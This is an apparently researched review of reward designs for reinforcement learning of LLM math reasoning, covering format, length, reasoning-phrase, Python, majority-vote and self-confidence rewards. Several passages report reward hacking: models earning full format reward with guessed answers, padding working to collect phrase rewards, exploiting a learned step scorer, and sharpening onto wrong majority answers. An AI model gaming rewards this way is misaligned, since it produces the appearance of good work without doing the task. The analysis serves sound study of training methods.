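On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combined reward beats correctness by 3.8 points, but this result is weaker than it looks because more than half of the lead comes from two extra problems on AIME. The team's best-known figure, 40.0% on AIME 2024 after training on MATH, is also weaker than it looks. The run solved four more problems than with either format or correctness alone, but on MATH-500 it only matched the correctness run, at 73.0%.

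However, the gains do not seem to come only from old test problems. On three test sets that the team considers free of leaks, the 7B model's average rose from 5.2% to 14.6% with a reward for format, 18.8% with one for format and length, and 16.3% with one for correctness. The gains also do not require the clipping that may explain the effect of random rewards, since a run without it still averaged 55.0% on the main benchmarks.

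### Whether length only prevents cut-off answers

A response that hits the length limit usually has no final answer, so the length term might help simply by preventing this. Some of the team's results suggest so. When the team moved the reward's peak to the maximum length, which removes the penalty for long responses, the responses grew until they were cut off. The same happened with a reward from earlier work that rises steadily with length, even when it was combined with a correctness reward, and by step 54 the limit cut off 52.9% of the responses. But these runs mainly show that a reward for length does damage without a penalty for long responses.

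Other results suggest that avoiding the length limit does not fully explain the gains. Under the combined reward, responses became about 14% longer late in training while accuracy rose. If only avoiding the limit mattered, rewarding very short responses should have worked well, but when the length reward peaked at a tenth of the maximum length, accuracy rose briefly and then declined. A run with the format reward and a penalty only for hitting the limit would test whether avoiding the limit is enough, but the team reports no such run.

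It's not clear that rewarding length helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The team also tried a length reward made of two straight lines with the same peak and endpoints as the curve. The model averaged 51.0% with it, slightly less than the 51.6% with format alone. The team takes this as evidence that the exact shape doesn't matter, because the score is close to the correctness run's. But if rewarding length helped, the straight-line version should have beaten format alone as well.

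Mathstral provides better evidence for the length term. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose only from 51.4% to 52.0% with the format reward, but reached 62.8% with the format and length reward, compared with 61.8% with the correctness reward. Adding the length term gained 54 problems over format alone, which is too large a difference to attribute to the choice of test problems, though it comes from a single training run.

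### When a format reward lowers accuracy

A format reward can also ruin a model. In a small 2026 experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was trained on 100 GSM8K problems with three rewards. The prompt asked for the final answer inside tags. The first reward was for using the tags, the second was for including the right number anywhere in the response, and the third combined the two, weighting format at 0.3 and accuracy at 0.7.

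| Reward | Answers in tags | Accuracy by last number |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 43.8% → 100% | 22.8% → 2.5% |
| Right number anywhere | 39.0% → 6.2% | 25.8% → 33.5% |
| Both | 39.0% → 83.8% | 25.8% → 32.5% |

The format run earned a perfect reward but lost almost all its accuracy. The second run gained 7.7 points when graded on the last number in the response and 12.1 points when graded by the reward's own rule, but a grader that accepts only tagged answers would have given it little credit.

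In a check of 500 responses, a language-model judge marked 140 as correct. Of these, the tag extraction rule accepted 44, the last-number rule accepted 128, and a rule that accepts the right number anywhere in the response accepted 135. That last rule also accepted 57 wrong answers, because the right number can appear in the working by accident.

With one run per reward and a very small model, this experiment can't show how often format training does such damage. But the cause is clear, because a bare guess inside the tags earns the full reward and the model gets nothing extra for writing out its working. Larger models trained for other tasks have had milder versions of the problem. In *MEM1* (2025), which trained a model to answer several questions through repeated searches, a penalty for misused tags made learning faster but left the final score at 0.466, compared with 0.709 without it.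 *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a rule against writing 70 or more characters after the boxed answer could cause early collapse, while simpler format rewards often worked best.

Learning one format can also make a model worse at using another. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct put its answer after the hash signs 95% of the time when asked to. After Chang and colleagues trained it to box its answers, that rate fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs, mostly because the model kept using the box. A grader that accepted only answers after the hash signs would have made this change in format look like a large loss of ability.

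A training run that rewards only format can show how much of a score a model can gain by meeting a particular grader's format requirements. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses such a run as a control for a confidence reward, which generally does better than the format reward alone.

Scoring the stored responses with a second grader can show, without any new training, whether the newly credited answers were already present before the format reward was applied. A training run with a format reward cannot show this.

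## Rewards for reasoning phrases and styles

A reasoning-phrase reward goes to responses whose working contains certain expressions, such as "first, I need to", whether or not the answer is right, while a format reward depends only on how the answer is presented. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reasoning-phrase reward. The model reached 70.21% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when trained with the correctness reward. They conclude that the model needs little new knowledge from reinforcement learning because it already learned to reason in pretraining.

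### The forty phrases

Lv and colleagues were studying errors in rewards. Even when they reversed the correctness reward on a random 40% of the problems, the model still reached 72.02%. They suspected that responses with wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them does little harm. To test this, they built a reward from the reasoning style alone:

1. They trained a model with the ordinary correctness reward and picked out 40 phrases that it used often and that seemed to indicate good reasoning.
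2. They searched each new response for these phrases and gave 0.025 for each occurrence, up to a total of 1.
3. They added a penalty for repetition, so that the model could not earn the reward by writing "We know that" over and over.

The training used PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems, with 4 rollouts per problem and a limit of 4,096 tokens per response.

The paper's example code differs slightly from this description in that it counts each phrase once, however often it appears, so a response must contain all 40 to get the full reward. The list includes ordinary connectives such as "therefore" and "for example", but also "wait", "try again", "not correct" and "doesn't work". The last four serve no purpose in a solution that goes straight to the answer. If such a solution contains 10 of the listed phrases, it gets 0.25, and adding a false start that contains those four raises the reward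 to 0.35.

The model's score rose from 5% to its peak early in training and then declined. By then, the model kept working through a few steps and going back over them until it reached the length limit, sometimes even after finding the right answer. The penalty for repeated 20-word sequences did not prevent this because the model reworded the steps when it revisited them.

This decline is not surprising, because hardly any response contains all 40 phrases and the model can nearly always earn more by writing more, as with the Baichuan team's steadily rising length reward. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) had earlier reported a related problem with rewards for individual reasoning steps. A learned model scored each step, and the model in training found patterns that earned high scores without making its answers more accurate.

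### Whether the model needed new knowledge

The phrase reward probably had a larger effect than the update procedure alone. When Lv and colleagues reversed the correctness reward on half the problems, which made it uninformative on average, training collapsed. But their conclusion about knowledge is stronger than the experiment supports.

The phrases came from a model trained on correctness, so the experiment still depended partly on right answers. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) describes how final-answer rewards push many models toward trying out branches, revising steps and correcting themselves. The phrase list passes on some of what the correctness signal had already selected, though forty short phrases can't contain much mathematics, so they pass on style rather than knowledge. Lv and colleagues note that the phrases were also common in models trained with noisier rewards, but those rewards were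 still partly based on correctness. A run with 40 phrases that are common in the untrained model would be a better test.

The 5% starting score is also misleading. Shao and colleagues measured the same model at 41.6% on the same benchmark, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowers its score. Much of the rise from 5% therefore probably came from giving answers in a readable format, even though the phrase reward doesn't check for a boxed answer. The phrase reward achieved 92% of the correctness reward's gain when measured from 5%, but 84% (28.6 of 34.3 points) when measured from 41.6%. This is only a rough correction because the two teams used different prompts.

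Some of the remaining gain may come from a change in style specific to Qwen2.5-7B. In Shao and colleagues' tests, the model usually wrote code, although it was more accurate when it reasoned in words. Phrases like "let me first" are typical of reasoning in words, so rewarding them may have discouraged code. Counting the responses with code before and after phrase training would show whether this happened.

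Finally, the score under the phrase reward peaks at 70.21% and later falls. The 75.85% under the correctness reward is also a peak, but that score levels off, so it matters little when training stops. Training with the phrase reward has to stop at the right moment, and finding that moment requires a set of problems with known answers.

None of this shows that correctness rewards teach new knowledge, but there is some evidence that they improve the reasoning itself. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) found that correctness training helped at every value of k on a version of pass@k that counts a problem as solved only if the working and the answer are both right. Such training doesn't make the reasoning reliable, however. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that a Qwen3-4B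 model trained on final answers scored much lower on AIME 2024 when the working also had to be right. The same check on a model rewarded for reasoning phrases would show whether the phrases come with sound steps.

The phrase reward seems more useful as a supplement. For open-ended questions, Lv and colleagues trained reward models, which predict human judgments of helpfulness, and added a small phrase reward to responses that these models scored poorly. On 200 test questions, a model trained with a 65%-accurate reward model trailed one trained with an 85%-accurate reward model by 25 points (wins minus losses). With the phrase reward added, it trailed by 8 points, and training did not collapse.

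### Rewarding, forcing and barring Python

A reward for one habit is easier to interpret than a reward for forty phrases. Shao and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code. They tried to increase it with a reward and a prompt, and to suppress it by withholding rewards.

Their Python reward gives 1 to any response that contains the string "python" and 0 to any other. Within 20 steps, over 99% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses contained code. Accuracy rose at least as much as with the prompt in both Qwen2.5-Math models, while the other models improved little. The researchers already knew that these two models were more accurate when their responses contained code, so the choice of this word, like that of the phrase list, depended on correct answers.

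We can learn little from the lack of improvement in some of the other models. OLMo2-7B and the Llama instruction-tuned models wrote no code before training, so their rollouts would all get 0 and GRPO would have nothing to reinforce. Gupta and Joshi argue more generally that a model can't exploit a flaw in a reward if it never produces the behavior that triggers it.

The prompt avoids this problem because it forces every response to open with a sentence about using Python. Its effect on MATH-500 scores, without any training, varied widely between models:

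| Model | Change (points) | Usual prompt | Forced Python opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +24.2 | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +15.0 | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +10.0 | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| OLMo2-7B | −1.2 | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | −2.8 | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −19.4 | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | −21.6 | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | −28.6 | 36.8% | 8.2% |

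For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gain is about what one would expect from using code more often. Originally, 35% of its responses contained no code, and these were correct 28.0% of the time, compared with 60.9% for responses with code. Raising the accuracy of the responses without code to 60.9% would add 11.5 points to overall accuracy, and the actual gain was 15.0 points.

The same calculation does not explain the drop for Qwen2.5-7B. Only 7.8% of its responses had no code, and 61.5% of those were right, so even if all of them became wrong, the score would fall by only 4.8 points, but it fell by 19.4. The forced sentence must therefore do more than make code more common. Perhaps it also makes the code worse.

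Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also extremely sensitive to prompts. Latin placeholder text raised its score to 68.8%, more than the Python sentence did. The Python prompt result alone is therefore weak evidence that code causes the gain, but the Python reward result also supports that explanation.

To suppress code, Shao and colleagues took three of their original rewards and paid them only to responses without the string "python". On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results over about 60 steps depended on the reward:

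- The format reward no longer improved the model.
- The incorrect-label reward did as well as before on MATH-500, but its gains on AMC and AIME shrank.
- The correctness reward still improved the model.

The format result suggests that most of the format reward's usual benefit comes through code. But barring Python also forces the model to give up its more accurate style. If it answered everything in words, at its original 28.0% accuracy for such answers, its score would drop by more than 20 points. A level score would mean that the format reward had considerably improved the answers in words.

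The correctness reward raised the score despite the same disadvantage. This is stronger evidence for the correctness signal than the comparison of total gains, because it rules out the easiest way for Qwen2.5-Math-7B to improve. The incorrect-label reward complicates this, since it also worked without code on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues suggest that this reward encourages the model to develop other useful habits, such as repeating itself less.

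Giving no reward to responses with Python helped models that write code badly. OLMo2-7B-SFT had lost accuracy with the ordinary format and incorrect-label rewards, but with this restriction it gained 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively. So control rewards can work outside the Qwen family if they discourage a habit that hurts the model. They may have failed on OLMo2 in the main comparison more because of the habits they strengthened than because the model needed a correctness signal.

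### Priming with wrong solutions

Another way to separate style from correctness is to teach the style before reinforcement learning begins. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues did this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

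After 250 steps of PPO, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 60% of the problems and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%, though both had started at a similarly low level. Qwen often checked its results and abandoned approaches that failed, while Llama rarely did. To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on example solutions, a step they call priming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the solutions to demonstrate both habits, as well as setting subgoals and working backward from the target. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen under the same reinforcement learning.

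Priming Llama with examples that showed the same habits but all ended in wrong answers worked as well as priming it with correct examples. Priming with empty working, or with placeholder text as long as the real examples, left Llama at about 30% to 35%, so extra length alone did not help.

These controls are better than those in the phrase experiment, but they test a different claim. The experiment shows that a correctness reward works much better when the model already has useful habits, and that the model can learn these habits from wrong solutions. It does not show that training can work without a correctness reward, because wrong solutions replaced right ones only in the priming, and the reinforcement learning that followed still rewarded correct answers. Countdown may also suit these habits unusually well, because it is easy to check an attempt and try another.

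When Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama with all four habits, training with the correctness reward strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two. Qwen at first wrote out its checks, as in "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it just tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A reward for such phrases would have discouraged this change, because the model still checked its attempts but no longer wrote the phrases.

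### Step-counting rewards found by automated search

More recently, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, had the language model Kimi K2 write 50 style reward functions in five rounds, and showed it the ranked results after each round. They tested each function by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K for 500 steps.

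The best function only counts lines. It gives 3 points for three or more non-empty lines of working, 2 for two, 1 for one and −1 for none. With this reward the model got 64.9% of the test problems right, compared with 43.8% without it. (The paper ranks rewards by F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. As defined there, F1 equals $2a/(1+a)$ for accuracy $a$, so it gives the same ranking as accuracy.)

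Both runs also included two format rewards and a correctness reward. Adding the line-count reward raised the score by 21 points, but this comparison does not show what the line-count reward would do without a correctness reward. Some of the gain may also come from better formatting, because the grader required the answer in particular tags. Rescoring the run without the line-count reward to accept correct answers outside those tags would help to show how much.

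Ahmadi and colleagues checked whether the model had learned to pad its working. The model wrote 6.1 lines on average, and its correct responses had more lines and more arithmetic than its wrong ones, which is some evidence against simple padding. The reward also gives the model no incentive to write more than three lines, whereas the phrase reward has no such early limit.

The search relied heavily on right answers because it ranked all 50 functions by their scores on the GSM8K test set, so the best score is probably somewhat inflated. As a control, Ahmadi and colleagues combined five functions drawn at random, and accuracy fell to 2.4%. They attribute the success of their other combinations to the ranking, but the random draw included a function that had already ruined training when added alone. Several random draws without that function would be a fairer comparison.

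## Rewards for agreeing with the majority answer

The phrase reward still depended on correct answers through the model that supplied its phrases. A majority-vote reward uses only answers from the model being trained, yet it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 27.1 points in Shao and colleagues' comparison.

Voting also improves a model's answers without any training. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest over many wrong answers, a large enough vote will nearly always be right. Training on the majority answer can plausibly make a single answer as accurate as the vote, but it's less obvious how it could make the model more accurate than that.

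### Test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on the problems of the test itself without seeing their answers. One step goes like this:

1. The model samples 64 responses to a test problem.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the label.
3. The trainer keeps 32 of the responses and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if not.
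4. GRPO updates the model, and the updated model votes afresh when the problem next comes up.

Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model on each test. The scores below are averages over 16 sampled answers per problem. GPQA is a set of graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
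| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The best-known result is Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 211% improvement on AIME 2024, or about eight more problems solved out of 30. Unlike random and format rewards, the majority-vote reward also works well outside the Qwen family. The Llama model in the table improved, and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct gained 10.2 points on MATH-500, although its AIME score fell from 0.8% to 0%.

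The gains on GPQA are much smaller. Each question has four options, and the two Qwen2.5-Math models started close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their votes contained little information. Wrong answers are also more likely to coincide when only three are possible.

Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are not comparable with those of models that never trained on the test problems. But after training on one of the tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also did better on the others.

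### Passing the accuracy of the first vote

If a model only learned to give its original majority answer every time, its accuracy could rise no higher than that of the original vote. Models trained with TTRL exceeded that limit. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of its original vote over 16 answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also ended above its original vote, taken over 64 answers, on every test.

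Zuo and colleagues mainly explain the gains in two ways. They argue that the labels improve along with the model, because a better model casts better votes, and that the rewards are more accurate than the labels. In their experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, 37% of labels and 92% of rewards were correct. They call a correct reward from a wrong label a "lucky hit". Such hits were common because the wrong answers were scattered, and the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of all answers.

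High reward accuracy means little here, though, because the untrained model got only 12.9% of these problems right. A reward of 0 for every response would have been accurate about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing.

There may also be a simpler reason for the gains. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500:

| Level | Accuracy | Mean response length (tokens) |
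|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% → 71.2% | 2,339 → 624 |
| 2 | 33.0% → 76.2% | 2,125 → 614 |
| 3 | 36.3% → 76.3% | 2,121 → 672 |
| 4 | 32.5% → 58.7% | 1,775 → 783 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% → 39.2% | 1,751 → 985 |

They conclude from the smaller gains on hard problems that the model lacked the necessary knowledge. But a lack of knowledge can't explain why the untrained model did worse on the easiest problems than on level 3 problems, or why it wrote its longest responses to the easiest ones. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, and many of these long ones probably rambled without reaching an answer, as this model's responses often do.

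Like the incorrect-label reward, the majority-vote reward teaches the model to finish its responses. Once the model has learned this on some problems, it will finish more often on others too, and its accuracy can exceed that of the first majority vote even if it learns no new mathematics.

Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the true answers, and its accuracy rose along nearly the same curve as with TTRL. The two rewards are identical when the majority answer is right, and this model's majority answers on MATH-500 are mostly right by the end of training, which helps explain the similarity. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about problems where the majority answer is wrong.

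### Fixed and renewed labels

TTRL recomputes its labels at every step, whereas Shao and colleagues fixed theirs before training. When the labels are recomputed, the model can earn the full reward by always giving the same answer, even a wrong one. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that worked through a problem correctly and then boxed "0" as its final answer, apparently because 0 had become its usual answer.

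*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) compared fixed labels, generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, with labels renewed during training. Performance was about the same, and training was more stable with the fixed labels. This counts against the idea that the model improves mainly because its labels improve.

Training can still fail when the labels are fixed. He and colleagues took one vote on each of 1,024 problems, then updated the model 1,024 times with the same rollouts and rewards. The share of answers that matched the vote rose to 100%, while accuracy on three competition tests fell to zero. This run is an extreme case, because ordinary training samples new rollouts as it goes. As a compromise, *Co-rewarding* takes labels from a copy of the model that changes slowly, and finds them more accurate than labels from a copy that never changes.

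### EMPO and the size of a cluster

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, trained on one set of problems and tested on a separate set. Their method, Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), sorts the rollouts for a problem into clusters of equivalent answers and rewards each rollout according to the share of rollouts in its cluster.

Suppose that 4 of 7 rollouts answer 12, 2 answer 15 and 1 answers 9. The two methods then give these rewards and GRPO advantages:

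| Answer | Rollouts | Majority-vote reward | Advantage | EMPO reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 1 | +0.87 | 4/7 | +0.84 |
| 15 | 2 | 0 | −1.15 | 2/7 | −0.84 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | −1.15 | 1/7 | −1.67 |

EMPO penalizes the runner-up less than the rare answer, which helps if the runner-up is right. Both methods still push the model toward 12.

The method also skips problems whose answers are too scattered or nearly unanimous. It measures the spread with semantic entropy, $H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, where $p_j$ is the share of rollouts in cluster $j$. In the example, $H$ is about 0.96. It would be 0 if all seven answers agreed and 1.95 if all seven differed.

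For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues trained on 20,000 problems from NuminaMath, a public collection, and averaged scores over five tests. For other subjects, they trained on 18,000 general reasoning questions, used a small language model to judge whether two answers meant the same thing, and tested on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

| Model | Test | Before | Five examples in the prompt | EMPO | Correctness reward |
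|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 28.1% | – | 42.1% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 30.7% | – | 48.1% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU-Pro | 6.8% | 35.3% | 34.1% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro | 32.1% | 46.8% | 50.1% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MMLU-Pro | 32.7% | 51.4% | 58.8% | 59.6% |

(In the conference version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues give the 7B model's mathematics scores as 33.7% and 51.6%.)

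EMPO seems to match or slightly beat the correctness reward on mathematics. But its 1.3-point lead on the 7B model comes entirely from AMC 2023, where it solved three more of the 40 problems. These two models also improved with every reward that Shao and colleagues tried, so a tie on them is weak evidence that the right answers are unnecessary for training.

On MMLU-Pro, the correctness reward did better than EMPO with all three models. Much of EMPO's gain there probably came from giving readable answers. The 3B model started at 6.8%, below the 10% or so expected from guessing among ten options. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, without any training, helped it slightly more than EMPO did. For the 7B model, the examples raised the score by 14.7 points and EMPO raised it by 18.0.

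Zhang and colleagues also measured pass@k for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Both EMPO and the correctness reward improved pass@k for small and moderate k, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the untrained model caught up and sometimes did better. They conclude that both kinds of training mostly help the model choose among solutions it could already produce.

### How the majority answer takes over

He and colleagues derive this effect for majority voting. They start from a common training objective:

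$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the new distribution over responses $y$, and the first term is its average reward. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ has moved from the old distribution, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. The best solution is known:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

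where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response with the majority answer has a reward of 1, so the numerator multiplies its probability by $e^{1/\beta}$. Every other response has a reward of 0 and keeps its old probability in the numerator. If the majority answer had a total probability of $p$, its new probability is therefore

$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Nothing in this formula depends on whether the majority answer is right.

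Take $\beta = 1$ and $p = 0.40$. Then $p\,e^{1/\beta}$ is 1.087, and $p'$ is 1.087/1.687, or 0.64. Applying the formula again gives 0.83 and then 0.93. The table shows what happens to accuracy if the majority answer is right, and what happens if it is wrong and the right answer starts at 25%:

| Update | Majority answer's share | Accuracy if the majority is right | Accuracy if the majority is wrong |
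|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 64% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 93% | 3% |

The average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.93 either way, so it can't be used to distinguish the two cases. When the vote is wrong, the reward is wrong for every rollout that gives either the majority answer or the right answer. In this example, the lucky hits, which are the rewards that are still accurate, fall from 35% of all rewards to 4% after three updates. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which rewarding a popular wrong answer makes it more popular, and tries to break it by checking answers with an external tool.

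A larger vote does not solve this problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between a model whose most probable answer is wrong and a vote that misses the most probable answer by chance. More rollouts reduce only the second kind of error. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. A vote of 9 rollouts is then wrong about 27% of the time, and a vote of 65 about 5%. If the model is right 40% of the time, increasing the vote from 9 to 65 rollouts raises the error rate from about 73% to about 95%.

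### The convergence theorem

He and colleagues prove that $p$ converges to 1 if the majority answer stays the same throughout training and each update makes at least some minimum progress. In the limit, the model gives only responses that lead to its first majority answer, in the same relative proportions as before training. If every update reached the best solution, each one would eventually multiply the gap $1 - p$ by $e^{-1/\beta}$, which is about 0.37 for $\beta = 1$.

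Real updates move the model only part of the way to the result the formula gives, and many training runs leave out the KL penalty, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of training than to its speed. The direction does seem right. He et al. trained a model on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. On one problem, the majority answer's share rose from 12.7% to 39.4% in ten steps and to 99.8% in fifty. The share reached at least 98.5% on all four problems, and the majority answer never changed.

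If the majority answers on a test never changed during training, a fully converged model would be exactly as accurate as the initial majority vote. TTRL finished above that accuracy, in some cases by 20 points or more, so the majority must have changed on many problems. The theorem applies to each problem separately, but a real run trains one network on all of them, and an update for one problem also changes the answers to others.

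### Training on one problem at a time

To see what happens without this interaction, He and colleagues picked 25 random problems from MATH-500 and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one separately, for 100 passes with 8 rollouts each. They used the average log-probability of the tokens in a response as the reward instead of the vote, which favors responses the model is confident in. The test is therefore indirect evidence about majority voting, though their theory predicts sharpening under both rewards.

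On 22 of the 25 problems, training did not change whether the model's answer under greedy decoding was right. It only made the model more certain of its original answer, right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

The net gain is one problem in 25, much smaller than the gains from TTRL. Some of the difference comes from how Zuo and colleagues measured accuracy. They averaged over sampled answers, and that average can rise a great deal when the model merely becomes more consistent. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average on AIME 2024 rose from 7.7% to 15.8%, but its greedy-decoding score was 20.0% both before and after training. Measurement can't explain all of the difference, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B's greedy score on the same test rose from 16.7% to 43.3%.

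In both problems that went from wrong to right, the highest-reward response was usually right even while the greedy answer was wrong. The model was already most confident in the right responses, and training changed its greedy answer to match them.

### Wrong votes that help on other problems

He and colleagues then chose six problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, and again trained the model on each one alone. As expected, training made the model more confident in its mistakes on these problems. But on two problems it had not trained on, its greedy answer went from wrong to right in every run.

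This is possible because the update that makes one wrong answer more likely also changes weights the model uses for every problem. It seems to make the model favor its more confident responses in general, which helps on problems where those responses are already right. As with Shao and colleagues' incorrect labels, the reward also reinforces any sound reasoning that precedes a wrong answer.

However, the two test problems were the same two that had gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so He and colleagues already knew that sharpening would help on them. The experiment shows that sharpening can carry over from one problem to another, but not how often it does more good than harm.

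A larger experiment used actual majority votes. He and colleagues selected 32 training problems on which the most common of the model's 64 answers was wrong and made up more than 40% of them. They then trained the model on these problems, rewarding agreement with the most common of 8 answers. In the first steps, one or two of these majority answers happened to be right, and after step 100 none were. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

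He and colleagues suggest that training on so few problems changes the model only locally. That would explain why the training did no harm, but not why the model improved. The model may have learned from the reward to finish its responses or to answer more consistently, neither of which requires correct labels. Training on the same 32 problems with random rewards would help show how much the votes contributed. *Spurious Rewards* gives some reason to suspect that they contributed little, at least for Qwen models.

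### Answers of middling frequency

How likely a label is to be wrong depends on how many responses agree on it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 responses per problem and compared how often each answer appeared with whether it was right. Frequent answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, but answers of middling frequency could easily be either. On 933 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, whether an answer was right was fairly predictable if it appeared at most 5 times or at least 45 times, but not if it fell in between.

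Their explanation uses Bayes' rule. The odds that an answer with frequency $x$ is right are

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid x)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(x \mid \text{right})}{P(x \mid \text{wrong})}$$

In the middle range, right and wrong answers are about equally likely to have a given frequency, so the last fraction is close to 1 and frequency is a weak indicator of correctness. An answer that appears 20 times in 64 may be a common mistake or the correct answer to a hard problem. It may win the vote and be rewarded despite being wrong, or come second and get 0 despite being right. Yu and colleagues conclude that answers in this range are the main source of wrong rewards in TTRL.

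GRPO makes unreliable majority labels more harmful because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If 4 of 32 rollouts match the label, each matching rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +0.58 if 24 match. This usefully emphasizes rare successes when the reward is for correctness, but with a majority vote it gives matching rollouts the most weight when the label is least reliable. Removing the normalization raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score after TTRL from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500.

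Yu and colleagues then built a method with three changes. It trains mainly on the most and least frequent answers, gives every rollout a fixed advantage of +1 or −1, and finally fine-tunes the model on its own majority responses. They added the changes one by one and averaged the scores over AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500:

| Model | TTRL | Fewer middling answers | Fixed advantages added | Fine-tuning added |
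|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.9 | 46.1 | 47.0 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 40.0 | 41.5 | 41.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.3 | 38.7 | 39.7 | 39.8 |

Leaving out middling answers helped the Llama model but made almost no difference to the two Qwen models. Wrong rewards may therefore not be what limits Qwen's gains, even if middling answers cause most of them. The largest improvement, 5.9 points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, came from the few minutes of fine-tuning that teach the model to repeat its own majority answers.

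## Rewards for the model's own confidence: self-certainty and entropy

A majority vote works only if software can compare the final answers, so it is no use for programming, where two correct programs rarely match word for word. Confidence rewards need only the model's token probabilities, so researchers can apply them to any text. In May 2025 several teams trained language models with the models' own confidence as the only reward, and some reported gains close to those from the correctness reward.

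### Three measures of confidence

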